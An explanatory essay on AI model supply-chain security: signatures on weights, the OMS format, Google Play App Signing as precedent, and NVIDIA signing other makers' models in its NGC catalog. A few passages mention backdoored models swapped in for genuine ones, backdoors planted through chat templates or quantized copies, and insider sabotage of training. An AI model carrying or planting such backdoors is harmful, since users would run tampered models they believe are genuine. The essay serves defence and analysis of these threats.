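# Should model hubs hold the signing keys and sign for the publishers of AI models?

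## What a signature on model weights proves and who can make it

A trained AI model is a set of computer files. The largest files hold the weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and a few small ones tell software how to load the weights and run the model. Companies, universities and hobbyists release models for anyone to use, mostly through hubs, which are sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle that host many publishers' models for download. Some companies also run vendor catalogs, which are curated collections of their own and other makers' models, such as NGC from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

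Someone who downloads a model usually wants exactly the files the publisher released, but inspecting the files does little to confirm that they match. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes backdoored networks that an attacker can quietly substitute for a genuine model and that misbehave only on inputs containing a trigger the attacker chose. A digital signature guards against this substitution. It is a short piece of data that anyone can check against the files, and the check fails if the files have changed since signing or if someone other than the expected signer signed them.

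Most publishers do not sign their models, so some hubs and catalogs sign for them or have built prototypes that would. This spares publishers the work, but it also lets a hub sign weights the publisher never released. How much that matters depends on what a signature proves and whose key makes it.

### Hashes, keys and certificates

Suppose a small research lab, Larch, releases a model of three files through a hub. The file `weights.safetensors` holds the weights, `config.json` describes the shape of the network, and `tokenizer.json` defines how to split text into the units the model reads. A user wants to download the model and run it.

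A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. According to Gan and Ghodsi, hashes are useful for security because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash, and hard to work back from a hash to an input that produces it. A user who hashes a file and gets the expected string can therefore treat the file as the expected one. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards, takes up to 26 seconds.

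Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who stands behind a file. To show that, Larch needs a key pair. The signing key is a secret number, and the public key is a matching number that Larch gives to everybody. Larch's software computes a signature from the signing key and some data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the data, and nobody without the signing key can feasibly make one that fits. Anyone who can use the signing key can sign in Larch's name, whether that is Larch, a thief, or a company Larch has entrusted with the key, and the signature doesn't show which of them made it.

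The user still has to know that a given public key is really Larch's. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual solution. A certification authority confirms Larch's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties Larch to the public key. The user's machine already holds a trust anchor, generally the authority's own certificate, and uses it to check Larch's certificate. Without such an authority, Larch must get its public key to users by some other route they trust. The hub's model page would be a poor choice if the hub is one of the parties the user wants to check.

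### The OMS format, step by step

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a common format for signing models, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. The procedure for Larch's model is as follows.

1. Larch's software hashes each of the three files.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of the three file paths with the hash of each.
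3. It signs the manifest with the signing key, so that one signature covers the whole list.
4. It saves manifest and signature together in a separate file, which Larch uploads beside the model. The three model files stay exactly as they were.
5. After the download, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the three files afresh and compares the results with the list.

Let H be the hash function, f₁, f₂ and f₃ the files that Larch signed, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ their paths. The manifest is M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), (p₂, H(f₂)), (p₃, H(f₃))} and the signature is s = Sign(signing key, M). A user who receives files g₁, g₂ and g₃ accepts them only if Verify(public key, M, s) succeeds and H(gᵢ) = H(fᵢ) for every i.

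Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature checking on a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model. The signing tool reports success on the untouched copy. After the user deletes `config.json`, the same command reports a mismatch, although every weight is still in place. Red Hat also explains that signing the list, instead of each file separately, prevents people from combining files that were signed at different times. With separate signatures, someone could combine Larch's new weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still pass.

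The signer chooses which files the signature covers, and the rest have no protection. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the open-source tool that implements the OMS format, skips Git's version-control files by default, and an example in Sigstore's documentation also leaves out the README. Anyone could then rewrite the README without invalidating the signature. Added files can also be a problem. NVIDIA uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, and according to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, strict verification should fail if someone has added an unsigned file. The user can turn off that check with one option, which is risky if the added file might be a script that runs.

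### From the training machine to the user

Larch's files leave the training machine, and an employee logs in to Larch's account at the hub and uploads them. The hub stores the files, and download servers, which another company may run, send copies to users' disks. Gan and Ghodsi list the hub, the connections on either side of it and the user's storage among the places where an attacker can tamper with model files.

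A signature covers only the part of this journey after signing. The table compares a signature Larch makes on the training machine with one the hub makes when it receives the files, assuming the user checks the signature just before loading the model.

| Where the tampering happens | Larch signed after training: does the check fail? | Hub signed on arrival: does the check fail? |
|---|---|---|
| During training | No | No |
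| Between training and upload, or through a stolen account password | Yes | No |
| In the hub's storage | Yes | Yes, unless the intruder can also use the hub's signing key |
| On the download servers | Yes | Yes |
| On the user's disk | Yes | Yes |

The second row is easy to overlook. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing on an open hub indicates that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the example of a malicious insider who alters a model after training and before publication. It recommends signing as early as possible, and at the latest when the files go into the hub. Even the earliest signature comes too late to protect against sabotage of the training itself. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged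 internal models at ByteDance, and a signature on the finished weights would have verified despite the sabotage.

CoSAI also writes that with model signing, the risk from a malicious or compromised distributor is "completely eliminated". This is true only if the producer signs before the distributor receives the files and the user verifies with a key or identity that did not come from the distributor. CoSAI assumes both conditions. If the hub makes the signature, the user has to trust the hub again.

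Someone also has to check the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how serving software fetches models, reports that producers do sign in practice but that enforcement on the download path "remains manual". The signature goes unused unless an operator has set up the check.

People who run models on their own computers often choose a quantized copy, in which a third party has stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. Larch's signature does not match such a copy, because every byte of the weights file may differ. The quantizer can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored copy just as validly. Someone could check for this by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories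 in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 they could score, none recorded enough about the conversion to let an outsider repeat it byte for byte from the record alone. The obstacle is partly missing documentation. In a trial on four repositories, once the researchers supplied two settings that the model pages had left out, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one type of processor.

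### Three claims behind a "signed" badge

Hubs and catalogs tend to reduce all this to a badge. NVIDIA's catalog, which uses OMS, marks models as "Signed", and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that hubs verify signatures themselves and display the result on the model page. Users could then repeat the check or rely on the result shown on the page, but an attacker who controlled the hub could put the badge next to any model.

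The badge most directly means that the files are unchanged since somebody signed them. It doesn't show how recent they are. An attacker can therefore keep serving an old release with a known weakness, and a check of the signature alone will succeed because the old files carry a genuine signature. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) describes this attack in its security design for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software.

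Readers of the badge will also assume that a particular party vouches for the files, so they need to know who signed as well as whether the signature is valid. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign a doctored copy of Larch's model and upload it, and the signature will verify against the forger's own public key. The user therefore has to specify in advance whose signature to accept. IBM signs its Granite models as an experimental feature, and the command in IBM's *Signature verification* includes the IBM identity that the user should expect.

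Signers can also vouch for different things. Larch can vouch that these are the weights it trained and meant to release, while a hub usually knows only that the files came from somebody logged in to Larch's account. The hub may check more. Cooper and colleagues expect a signer to confirm who submitted the code and whether they had the authority to do so, and they allow for further checks on the code itself, but the signature looks the same however carefully the signer checked.

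Many people will also read "signed" as "safe", which no signature establishes. NVIDIA's guidance on agent skills is blunt about this: ["Signing does not prove a skill is safe."](NVIDIA) 

The same guidance recommends scanning and reviewing a skill before anyone signs it. CoSAI likewise notes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can sign a claim about these properties, such as the model's score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, so users who find it false know whom to stop trusting.

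### What encrypted downloads and checksums already give

Even before anyone signed models, encrypted connections gave users some protection. TLS, the encryption that web browsers use, lets the user's machine confirm which server it has reached and prevents anyone in between from altering the files unnoticed. Kuppusamy and colleagues recount that PyPI once relied on hashes to reveal damaged downloads but did not require encrypted connections, so an attacker on the network could easily change the packages. Encryption does not protect users from altered files on a download server or an unofficial mirror, because it secures only the connection to that server.

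A checksum is a hash that a site publishes beside a file. It detects accidental damage, and also tampering if the user gets the checksum from somewhere the attacker cannot change it. If the checksum is on the same server as the file, an intruder can replace both.

A user can do better by saving the hash at the first download and checking every later download against it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, explains that a matching hash shows that the bytes have not changed since the user recorded them, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. With the saved hash, the user would detect a later swap of the files, even one made by the hub. The user cannot use it to check the first download or a new version, which needs a new hash.

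A hub's signature mainly adds a check that users can run on any copy of the files, including one from a mirror, a colleague or a company archive, even months after the download. They need to obtain the public key only once. If the hub keeps its signing key away from its storage servers, an intruder who can overwrite files still cannot sign the replacements. The signature adds no protection against the hub itself, because the hub can sign whatever it chooses to deliver.

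### Signatures by maintainers and signatures by servers

Registries of ordinary software packages faced this choice earlier. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two approaches in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. On Maven, a Java registry, maintainers sign their own packages. On NPM, a JavaScript registry, maintainers upload their packages and the registry signs them. The first approach is more work for maintainers, but users can confirm that they have the package the maintainer signed. Under the second, users cannot detect malicious changes that happen while the registry is handling the package.

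PyPI's designers considered both having PyPI sign packages and having developers sign their own. The 2013 proposal has PyPI sign every upload automatically with online keys, which are kept on its own servers. Developers don't have to do anything, and users are protected against bad mirrors and download servers as long as attackers cannot get those keys, which the proposal assumes they cannot. *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) drops that assumption. Developers sign their own packages, and PyPI signs the records of which developer's key belongs to which project.

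There are also intermediate cases. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that on Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications, maintainers did the signing while an associated service, Notary, stored and managed the keys. On Hugging Face, publishers could sign individual commits, the recorded changes to a repository. A repository could mix signed and unsigned commits, so a signature covered one change and not necessarily the whole model.

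For model weights, five arrangements are worth comparing:

- With a publisher-held key, only the publisher can use the signing key.
- With a platform-held key, the key belongs to one publisher or app, but the platform keeps it and uses it.
- With a catalog key, the platform signs everything it distributes with its own key and in its own name.
- With a countersignature, the platform adds a second signature to one that the publisher has already made.
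- With identity-based signing, the signer uses a key that lasts minutes, and a certificate ties that key to an account.

Either a model's maintainers or a hub's servers can make an identity-based signature. IBM signs Granite under an IBM identity, which IBM's own login service confirms. In a design from the OpenSSF, the hub confirms the uploader's identity, obtains the short-lived certificate and signs the model during the upload. Larch's name would appear on the signature in both cases, even though the hub would make the signature in the second.

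## The view that the platform should hold the key: Google Play App Signing

Android developers once had to keep their own signing keys. In 2017 Google Play, the main store for Android apps, began offering to keep the keys for them through a service called Play App Signing, which it now requires for nearly all new apps. Google's reasons make a strong case for platform-held keys, and some would apply equally to a hub that signed for model publishers.

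### One key for the life of an app

Android apps reach phones as APK files, which Android installs only if they have a valid signature. Developers can make the signing certificate themselves, so a first-time user learns little from the signature about who wrote the app. The signature matters more for updates, because Android rejects an update if its key differs from that of the installed version. An attacker who imitates an app's name and icon therefore cannot replace the copy already on someone's phone.

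Under this rule, a developer who lost the key could never update the app again, and anyone who stole it could replace the app with a malicious version, as Google (2017) explained when it launched the service. In both cases, the developer's only remedy was to publish a new app with a new key and ask every user to install it. Google also recommends keys that stay valid for at least 25 years, so a small company had to keep one key safe for decades as its staff and computers changed.

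Android 9 later allowed an app to change its signing key. According to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3*, the update must include a proof of rotation, which links the new key to the old one. Creating that proof requires the old key, so a developer who has lost it can't use rotation to replace it, and a thief who has it could create a proof too.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, measured how well developers protect their keys. Every month from April 2023 to August 2024, they searched public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for keystores, the password-protected files that hold Android signing keys. They found 56,510 keystores, of which 46,619 (82.5%) were in the same repository as their password in plain text. Removing duplicates left 5,673 keystores that anyone could open.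 The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456".

A leaked key is dangerous only if a real app uses it. The researchers compared the keys with the signatures on 4,196 apps and found that 278 apps were signed with one of them. Of these, 252 came preinstalled on phones. Twelve of the 13 keys used to sign the preinstalled apps had never been secret, because they were test keys that Google publishes with Android's source code and tells manufacturers never to use in released software. The other 26 apps came from public stores and made up a little over 1% of the roughly 2,000 popular store apps in the collection. Nineteen of the 26 were not on Google Play.

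The rate is low, but the makers of those 26 apps included Baidu and Xiaomi, so even large, wealthy companies made the error. The researchers used Baidu's leaked key to sign a doctored copy of its keyboard app. A test phone accepted the copy as an update, and the app then recorded whatever the user typed. Meng and colleagues told the affected developers, but by the time of writing only one maker of a store app had finished replacing its key.

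### The upload key and the app signing key

Play App Signing uses two keys. The developer signs each upload with an upload key so that Google can verify who sent the app. Google keeps the app signing key and uses it to sign the files that phones install.

Suppose Larch, the small lab from the earlier example, makes an Android app that runs its model on the phone. By default, the process goes like this:

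1. Larch creates the app in Google's developer console, and Google generates the app signing key on its own servers.
2. Larch generates an upload key on its own computer.
3. Larch packs its code and other files into an app bundle, signs the bundle with the upload key and uploads it. Phones cannot install a bundle directly.
4. Google checks the upload signature to confirm that the bundle came from Larch.
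5. Google builds APKs from the bundle, each suited to a particular kind of phone.
6. Google signs those APKs with the app signing key and delivers them.
7. Each phone checks the signature and, if it already has the app, checks that the key is one it can accept for an update.

Let B be the bundle, u the signature that Larch makes on it, and A_d the APK that Google builds for phones of type d. Google accepts the bundle if Verify(upload public key, B, u) succeeds. It then computes s_d = Sign(app signing key, A_d) for each type of phone. A phone of type d checks Verify(app public key, A_d, s_d). It never receives u, so Larch's signature protects the bundle only on its way to Google.

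Users therefore depend on Google to build the APKs faithfully. CommonsWare's *Uncomfortable Questions About App Signing* (2020) objects that Google could put anything in them. Google has promised not to change an app's code without the developer's knowledge or approval, and offers developers an optional extra signature over the code, called code transparency.

When the service began, developers still uploaded finished APKs, and Google removed their signatures and added its own. Google introduced app bundles in 2018. Bundles make downloads smaller because each phone gets only the parts it needs, but Google has to be able to sign the APKs it builds from them. *Answers to your questions about Play App Signing* (Elliott, 2020) reports that more than 500,000 apps were using the format by May 2020. Google has required it for new apps since August 2021, except for private apps that companies distribute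 to their own staff. Google's *Android App Bundle frequently asked questions* now gives the number of apps using bundles as over 1 million.

*Mixed Signals* (2022), a study of how to tell who made an Android app, treats the signing certificate as already weak evidence of authorship, and weaker still under Play App Signing, because the signer may be Google. An investigator who finds a malicious app can no longer assume that whoever wrote it also had the key.

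### When a key goes missing

If Larch loses its upload key, it generates a new one and asks Google for a reset, giving a reason and attaching the new certificate. In 2017 Google said that its staff would verify the developer's identity before approving a reset. The app signing key stays the same, so phones keep accepting updates and users notice nothing.

A stolen upload key does limited damage for the same reason. Kaliciński, a Google employee, explains in *Google Play 앱 서명 관련, 자주 묻는 질문 & 답변* (2020), a set of answers for Korean developers, that a thief cannot use the key to sign an APK that phones would accept. To get anything onto users' phones, the thief would have to upload a bundle through Larch's Google Play account. Stealing the app signing key is worse, because the thief can then make a malicious APK that any phone would treat as genuine. But Kaliciński notes that a thief without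 access to the developer's account still has to persuade people to install the file from outside the store.

Google's system therefore has two barriers, the account and the upload key, so someone who has stolen only Larch's password cannot publish an update. People who cite Play App Signing as a precedent for hubs can easily miss that developers still hold a key and sign every release with it. Losing that key is no longer a disaster, but using it is still a chore. A hub that signed whatever arrived from a logged-in account would be easier to use than Google Play but would have one fewer barrier.

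### The arrangement in late 2026

Google generates the keys by default. According to Google's *Use Play App Signing*, advanced developers can instead supply a copy of their own key, but only before the app's first public release. A Google tool encrypts the key for transfer. The main reason to supply a key is to publish in several stores with the same one, so that a user who installed the app from one store can update it from another. The developer could then lose or leak their own copy, and Kaliciński advises keeping backups and testing them regularly.

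Developers can upload a signing key to Google's servers, but nobody can download one, including the developer it belongs to. This protects keys against theft, as Google says, but it also makes leaving harder. If Larch accepts the default and later wants to sell its app in other stores, it can download APKs that Google has already signed and give those to the stores. It will need Google to sign every later version too, unless it uses a different key there and accepts that a copy installed from one store can't be updated from another.

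The biggest recent change concerns quantum computers, which could one day forge signatures made with today's usual methods. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 is Getting a Post Quantum Cryptography Upgrade* (2026) reported Google's plan in March 2026, and Android 17 came out in June with support for ML-DSA, a new type of signature designed to resist such attacks. New apps on Google Play now get hybrid signatures automatically. The app has three keys:

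- an RSA key, of the older kind, for phones with Android 16 or earlier
- a second RSA key for Android 17 and later
- an ML-DSA key, also for Android 17 and later

A phone running Android 17 accepts the app only if the signatures from both of the app's keys are valid, so an attacker would have to break the old signing method and the new one.

Doing this by hand would be a lot of work. The Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v3.2* tells developers of existing apps to generate two new keys, attach the app's full signing history to both, and keep signing with the old key for older phones. They must also mark the older signature so that nobody can strip out the hybrid one unnoticed. If they later sign an update with only one of the two new keys, without a proper rotation, Android 17 rejects it. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* uses this difficulty to argue for central custody,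 since changing keys across billions of devices is complicated and Google can do it for developers who would otherwise have to manage the keys themselves. Google made a similar point in 2020 about an earlier improvement to Android signatures, saying that many apps had still not adopted it and would get it with no further work if they enrolled in Play App Signing.

Developers still have to register all three fingerprints with services such as Google Maps, which recognise an app by the fingerprint of its signing key.

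Developers can also ask for a new app signing key, up to once a year, if the old one has leaked or grown weak. In 2020 the new key applied only to new installations, and existing users kept receiving updates under the old one. The upgrade now reaches existing users as well, but how well it protects them depends on their phones:

| Android version | What happens after a key upgrade |
|---|---|
| 17 and later | Android insists on the upgraded hybrid keys |
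| 13 to 16 | Android insists on the latest RSA key |
| 7 to 12 | Android does not insist on the upgraded key. Google Play Protect, a separate security check, looks for the latest RSA key unless the user has turned it off |

Someone with a stolen old key could therefore still attack some older phones. Google plans to prompt developers to upgrade their keys at least every two years, which would limit how long a stolen key stays useful on newer phones.

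### Keeping the key in the developer's own cloud project

Google does let some developers control the key while it builds the APKs. This option is for developers with very specific security requirements, such as having to use a phone manufacturer's keys. They create a project in Google Cloud and generate or import the key in its key management system. They then give the account that connects to Google Play's API permission to sign with the key.

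Google discourages this and lists what the developer gives up. Google Play can no longer provide disaster recovery, presumably because it has no copy of the key to fall back on if the developer deletes the key or loses the project. If something is wrong with the APKs Google built for an existing release, it cannot rebuild and re-sign them as it normally can, so the developer has to upload a new release. Some optimisations may not work, and hybrid signing may be unavailable.

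In return, the developer can log how the key is used and can presumably cut off access by withdrawing the permission. But Google recommends allowing for at least 350 signing requests a second, which is too many for anyone to inspect by hand. The developer therefore decides who may use the key, but in practice does not approve each signature. The key also remains in Google's cloud, so a developer who distrusts Google as a whole gains little.

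Still, the option separates two powers that Play App Signing usually combines, building the files and owning the key that signs them. Google's objections to separating them are about recovery and convenience. A hub could offer publishers the same choice. A model needs one signature per release, so a person could realistically approve each one.

### The argument in four premises

Google's case comes down to four claims:

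1. Publishers lose signing keys and let others steal them.
2. A large platform guards keys better than most publishers do.
3. A publisher who has lost a key can recover only if someone else holds one that users' devices will accept.
4. A platform that builds the files users install has to be able to sign them.

Google adds that many distributors, such as Amazon, work this way. According to the *Developer Console*, Amazon's app store removes the developer's signature and applies an Amazon signature that is unique to that developer and the same across all of the developer's apps. The store also builds APKs from bundles and can add copy protection if the developer requests it. Amazon has since closed the store to apps for Android phones, so the practice now mostly applies to its own devices. Other stores' use of this arrangement shows that it is workable but gives no independent reason to think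 it is safe.

The claim that publishers mishandle keys very likely holds for models. Meng and colleagues found leaks that happened because developers had put a keystore and its password in the same public repository as their code. Model publishers use public repositories too, and a research lab has no obvious reason to be more careful than Baidu. Android developers cannot publish an app without a signature, so before 2017 they had to keep their own keys, and might keep them badly. A large difference is that model publishers can publish without signing, and most do. Platform custody would therefore often replace no signature at all, which makes it look better for models than for Android apps, at least as long as users understand who made the signature.

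Whether a platform guards keys better than developers do depends on the platform. Google says it keeps developers' keys on the same infrastructure as its own, encrypted on dedicated servers, with strict limits on access and a tamper-evident record of every operation. It also backs up the keys and tests the backups. Kaliciński asserts that most developers' security falls short of this. He offers no figures, but the GitHub leaks make the claim plausible. Meng and colleagues recommend services like Play App Signing, especially for teams without mature procedures. Their study also found that Google was one of the manufacturers that had signed a system component with a public test key, in its case on Pixel phones. This did not involve the servers behind Google Play, but it shows that even excellent infrastructure protects only the keys stored on it.

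Hubs vary widely in how well they could protect signing keys. A hub owned by a big cloud company might match Google's protection. A university archive or a start-up would have to buy or build that protection, and until it did, a careful publisher might well be the safer custodian. IBM and NVIDIA run serious security operations of their own, so either they or the hub could be safer.

### Do model loaders refuse a new signer?

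The claim about recovery is strong mainly because of Android's rule on updates. Losing a key was a disaster because a billion phones would reject any update signed with a replacement key. If the software that loads models has no such rule, losing a key harms a model publisher far less.

No widely used model loader appears to have such a rule. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found more than 21,000 places in public code that referred to 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a security scanner. They then looked for recurring patterns in how programs used the models, based on 1,156 Python files, and none of the patterns included a check of where a model came from. Since the method picks out common patterns, it could miss a few careful programs, and people who use flagged models may be less careful than most. But a check built into the usual loading tools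 would probably have appeared in the patterns.

The closest equivalent works on servers. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across groups of machines. An administrator enters the identity or public key that should have signed the model and labels the programs to protect. A labelled program starts only if the add-on can verify the model's signature. Sigstore called this an early version, and Red Hat has since packaged it for its customers. A talk at the developer conference DevConf.CZ, *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), described combining it with rules that block all unsigned models.

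If the administrator leaves Larch's identity in the settings, a later release from a different signer will fail, much as it would on Android. But somebody had to enter the identity and label the program, whereas Android automatically records the first key it sees for each app on every phone, and its users need not know that keys exist. Elsewhere, verification is either a separate step, as with IBM's Granite models, or part of a research prototype. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) includes a loader for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, that verifies a model as it loads, and Gan and Ghodsi recompute a model's hashes on the graphics processor for the same purpose. Both check a model against the signature that comes with it, which does not detect a change of signer between releases.

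If Larch lost its signing key, its existing releases would still verify. It could generate a new key, publish the new public key and sign its next model with that. Users who had saved the old key would have to replace it, but an attacker could announce a "new Larch key" just as easily. Larch would therefore need a channel that its users already trusted, as it did for its first key. That is a real problem, but a much smaller one than having to abandon an app and all its users. People also tend to choose a new model deliberately, whereas phones need regular security updates for apps they already have.

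If loaders started to remember signers, users would gain the protection that Android users have, but publishers would face the old Android problem of lost keys. The case for a custodian would then be much stronger. Even so, a publisher needs only a spare key to recover, and the platform is one of several places to keep it. Larch could put a backup in a bank vault, or use its current key to authorise a successor in advance and store the successor offline, as Android's proof of rotation would allow. A small lab may do neither, so the case for a custodian still depends on how careful publishers are.

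### Who builds the files

The claim that whoever builds the files must sign them applies least well to model hubs. Google Play needs signatures on APKs that did not exist when the developer uploaded the bundle. A hub normally delivers the publisher's files unchanged, so the publisher's own signature remains valid. Hubs and catalogs that convert models into other formats are the exception.

Google Play already distributes some models this way. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes a service for including models in an app bundle, in packs of up to 1.5 gigabytes after compression. Ignoring compression, a pack of that size holds about 750 million parameters at 16 bits each. A model installed with the app arrives as an APK, so Google signs it with the app signing key it holds. Other models download later into the app's own storage. Developers can also provide several variants of a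 model, such as a larger one for phones with more memory, and Google Play sends each phone the right one.

Even here, the developer makes the weights, and Google selects and packages them. Larch could sign a manifest for each variant before adding the variant to the bundle, and its app could verify that manifest before loading the model, regardless of who signed the APK. But Google also builds and signs the app that does the verifying, which weakens the check.

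## Vendor catalogs that sign other makers' models

Google signs each Android app with a key that belongs to that app. NVIDIA's arrangement is simpler in NGC, its catalog of software for NVIDIA processors. It signs the models it publishes there, including some from other companies, in its own name with a catalog key. A valid signature shows that the files came from NVIDIA, but someone downloading Meta's Llama may want to know whether they came from Meta.

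### How NVIDIA signs

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company began signing models in March 2025 and was the first major model hub to do so. It signs each version of a model after optimising and packaging it, just before publication, so the signature covers the files that users download. A "Signed" badge appears on the model's page and in its version history.

To check a model, a user installs the open-source tool for the OMS format, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs one command. The same certificate, printed in full in NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide*, works for every signed model in the catalog. The certificate lists the "NVIDIA Model Signing Root CA" as both its holder and its issuer, so no outside authority vouches for it. It is valid from March 2025 to February 2055, and its key may sign only other certificates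 and lists of withdrawn ones. Presumably NVIDIA signs models with subordinate keys, which it can replace without users having to do anything.

NVIDIA's documents differ slightly on how much it signs. The user guide says signing began in April 2025 and promises signatures for all "NVIDIA models", while the security white paper says signing has started and describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. NGC also carries content from independent software vendors. Users therefore have reason to check the particular version for the badge.

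A catalog key has advantages for customers. A company that runs models from twenty makers can check them all with one certificate, and NVIDIA can sign a model whose maker has never signed anything. NVIDIA also scans the software in NGC for known vulnerabilities and stray private keys, and tests it on a range of machines. A customer who already runs NVIDIA's drivers may reasonably care more about NVIDIA's approval than about an unfamiliar lab's signature.

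### Llama 3.1 under NVIDIA's signature

NVIDIA's announcement illustrates the badge with the NGC page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The caption calls the model an "example NVIDIA model", although Meta trained it.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* works through a similar case, the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The instructions are for customers of NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made packages for running models:

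1. The user finds out which configuration of the model the package is running.
2. The user looks up which NGC version that configuration downloads. In the example, the version is called `bf16-tool-calling-fix`.
3. The user downloads that version's files from NGC.
4. The user downloads the signature, also from NGC.
5. The user downloads NVIDIA's certificate, again from NGC.
6. The tool checks the files against the signature and certificate.

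A successful signature check shows that NVIDIA published these files and that they haven't changed since it signed them. It shows nothing directly about Meta, because the check doesn't use Meta's keys. The user relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the real Llama and made only harmless changes to it.

The version's name suggests that someone changed something. "bf16" is a 16-bit number format, and the rest of the name sounds like a fix to how the model calls other software. NVIDIA probably made the fix itself, though it could have copied one from Meta. A fix like that might change only a small text file, such as the template that formats a conversation for the model. But Liu and Tsai cite attacks that plant a backdoor through the template alone, so users can't ignore a change just because the weights stayed the same.

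A determined user could check the hashes in the signed manifest against the files in Meta's own repository. A matching hash would show that NVIDIA had not changed that file, and any mismatches would show which files differ. This works only if NVIDIA kept the model divided into the same files as Meta did, and if the user gets Meta's copies from a source they trust. NVIDIA could make it clearer to other users who signed the model by changing the badge to "Signed by NVIDIA".

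### When the certificate comes from the catalog

Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions get the model, signature and certificate all from NGC. An attacker who controlled everything NGC sent to a user could alter the weights, generate a key pair, write a certificate in NVIDIA's name and sign the altered weights. The user's tool would accept them, because the only certificate it had would be the attacker's.

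A user who already has the true certificate would catch this:

| What the attacker can do | User fetches the certificate from NGC each time | User saved the true certificate earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Alter files on a mirror or the user's disk | Check fails | Check fails |
| Alter model files in NGC's storage and nothing else | Check fails | Check fails |
| Replace model, signature and certificate together | Check succeeds | Check fails |
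| Sign with NVIDIA's own key | Check succeeds | Check succeeds |
| Alter the weights before NVIDIA signs them | Check succeeds | Check succeeds |

The copy of the certificate in the user guide helps here because it is on NVIDIA's documentation site, not in NGC. A user can compare it with the NGC copy once and keep the certificate for years. An attacker would have to control both sites to fool someone who did this at the start. Since NVIDIA runs both, the comparison gives no protection against NVIDIA.

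Other companies already publish the information needed to check a signature separately from the signed files. Red Hat tells users to download the key for checking its signed container images (packages of ready-to-run software) from its Customer Portal, not from the registry that serves the images. IBM's Granite models are on Hugging Face, but IBM tells users on its own website which signing identity to expect. An intruder at Hugging Face could replace a Granite model and its signature but could not change the identity given on IBM's website.

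### Why a converted model has a new hash

NVIDIA optimises models before it signs them, and hubs may convert uploads into other formats. A small example of quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, shows why the publisher's signature is no longer valid for the converted model.

Suppose a model from Larch, the small lab, has four weights, each stored in 16 bits. To store each in 4 bits, a catalog divides every weight by a shared scale, here 0.13, and rounds the result to a whole-number code from −7 to 7. To run the model, the software multiplies the codes by the scale.

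| Larch's weight | Divided by 0.13 | Stored code | Weight after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.13 |
| −0.48 | −3.69 | −4 | −0.52 |
| 0.91 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.91 |
| 0.30 | 2.31 | 2 | 0.26 |

If the scale takes 16 bits, the new file needs 32 bits where Larch's needed 64. Real formats save more, because more weights share each scale.

Now take a toy hash in place of SHA-256. Multiply the first number in the file by 1, the second by 2 and so on, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Larch's file, written in hundredths, contains 12, −48, 91 and 30:

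12×1 − 48×2 + 91×3 + 30×4 = 309, which leaves a remainder of 18.

The catalog's file contains the scale, 13 hundredths, followed by the four codes:

13×1 + 1×2 − 4×3 + 7×4 + 2×5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 41.

Larch signed a manifest that lists 18, but the user's software computes 41, so the check fails. The user can't undo the conversion to recover 18, because rounding removed the difference between 0.12 and 0.13.

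The check would also fail if the catalog had secretly changed the 7 to a 6. With only Larch's signature, the user therefore cannot tell an honest conversion from sabotage.

### Who signs the converted file?

CoSAI, an industry group, wants whoever produces a derived model, including a quantized one, to sign it. NVIDIA's practice fits this rule, since it signs after its own optimisation. The user then knows who is responsible for the file, but not whether the conversion was done honestly. A signature may be reassurance enough if it comes from a large company with customers to lose, but it is much less reassuring from an unknown account on Hugging Face.

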